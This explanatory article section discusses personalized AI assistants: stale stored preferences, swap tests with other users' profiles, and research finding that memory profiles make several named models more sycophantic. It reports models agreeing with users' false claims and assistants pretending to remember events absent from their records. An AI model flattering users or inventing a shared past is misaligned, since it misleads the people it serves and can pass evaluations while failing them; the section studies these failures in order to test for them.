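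Preferences also change after an assistant has stored them. Suppose an estimate had a correlation of 0.6 with a user's preference when the assistant recorded it, and that people's current preferences have a correlation of 0.5 with their preferences at that time. If the changes are unrelated to the errors in the estimate, its correlation with the current preference is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The raw estimate's squared error has then risen from 0.8, which was better than the shared default, to 1.4, which is worse. The assistant can avoid this by shrinking old estimates further toward the default, or by asking again when a decision is important.

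### Flattery that passes for personalization

An assistant with a profile can also please its user by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy when it is excessive. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this using conversations from 38 US college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it 90 messages on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information from those conversations. A language model judged whether the advice acknowledged any fault by the person asking.

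Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user, increased agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Personal information explained only part of the effect, because Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more agreeable after an artificial conversation unrelated to the user.

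The students also rated political explanations written for them. The explanations moved toward a student's own views only when the model had inferred those views accurately. Predicting a user's views more accurately can therefore make this kind of flattery worse.

Agreeing with users is appropriate when they are right, as they often are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for artificial users, and counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. Placing a user's profile just before that user's message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect.

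Evidence is mixed on whether users' choices encourage assistants to agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human preference data and found that people favored the more agreeable reply only slightly, often where agreement was appropriate. For false claims on moral and interpersonal matters, however, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. A reward model fitted to a single user who rewards flattery could learn to predict that preference correctly.

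One safeguard is to let a profile affect how an assistant explains something but not whether it corrects the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest restricting or omitting profiles when a task calls for factual correction. The assistant also shouldn't invent a shared past. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with long-term memory, includes questions about events missing from the assistant's records to check whether it will pretend to remember them.

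### How to test a deployed assistant

A developer can test whether personalization works by preparing three replies to the same request: one using the shared default, one using the user's own profile, and one using another user's profile. Users then rate the replies without being told which is which. The table shows the share of replies that users found satisfactory in three invented outcomes.

| Outcome | Shared default | Another user's profile | Own profile |
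|---|---|---|---|
| The default needs improving | 70% | 73% | 74% |
| Personalization works | 70% | 62% | 76% |
| The estimates need shrinking | 70% | 60% | 70% |

In the top row, a developer who compared only the default with the user's own profile would credit personalization with a 4-point gain. Three of those points come from a change that works for anyone, such as shorter replies, which the developer could make for everyone without storing personal data. In the bottom row, the wrong profile does much worse than the right one, so the profiles distinguish between users. But even the right profile does no better than the default, perhaps because the assistant exaggerates what it has inferred.

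Liu and colleagues measured how much a user's profile raised the probability that the model gave to what the user really wrote or chose. Replacing the whole profile with another user's left only 12 percent of the gain, while replacing its records with other people's records on the same subjects left 59 percent. Much of the benefit therefore came from having relevant examples, whoever supplied them. If the only comparison had been with a random stranger's profile, that benefit would have been mistaken for knowledge of the individual. Replacing the profile had a smaller effect on the finished output. With another user's whole profile, the quality score was 98.0 percent of the score with the user's own.

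In a live test, the developer should swap only general settings between users, such as response length, tone and how often the assistant asks before acting. Swapping stored facts could reveal one user's private information to another.

The test also needs plenty of data. Users might choose the reply based on their own profile over one based on another user's profile 55 percent of the time. With 100 independent choices, the standard error would be 5 percentage points, too large to distinguish that result from chance. With 1,000 choices, it would be 1.6 points. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the developer needs many users, not just many ratings.

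Replacing the users with a language model is risky. Balepur and colleagues gave four models the same material as their participants and had them predict which outputs each person would like. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. Hong and colleagues trained a judge that did much better on 800 real choices between two replies. It picked the user's choice 76.9 percent of the time without a profile and 81.9 percent with one, compared with 82.7 percent for human annotators. The profile helped most on pairs in which the better reply had adapted to the user's preferred style, raising accuracy from 62 to 76 percent. The researchers had sorted the pairs by the reason one reply was better, so the figures do not measure how often a profile helps in everyday use.

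A judge needs its own swap test. Hong and colleagues' judge preferred the profile-based answers 37.5 percent of the time when it had no profile and 45.2 percent when it had the correct one. A scrambled profile removed only 57 percent of this difference, so part of the apparent benefit came from having any profile at all.

An assistant that tells each user what they want to hear can pass all of these comparisons, because it will do better with the right profile than with the wrong one, and its users may rate it above the default. Developers therefore need a separate set of requests in which the user is mistaken, to check whether the assistant corrects the mistake as often with the profile as without it.
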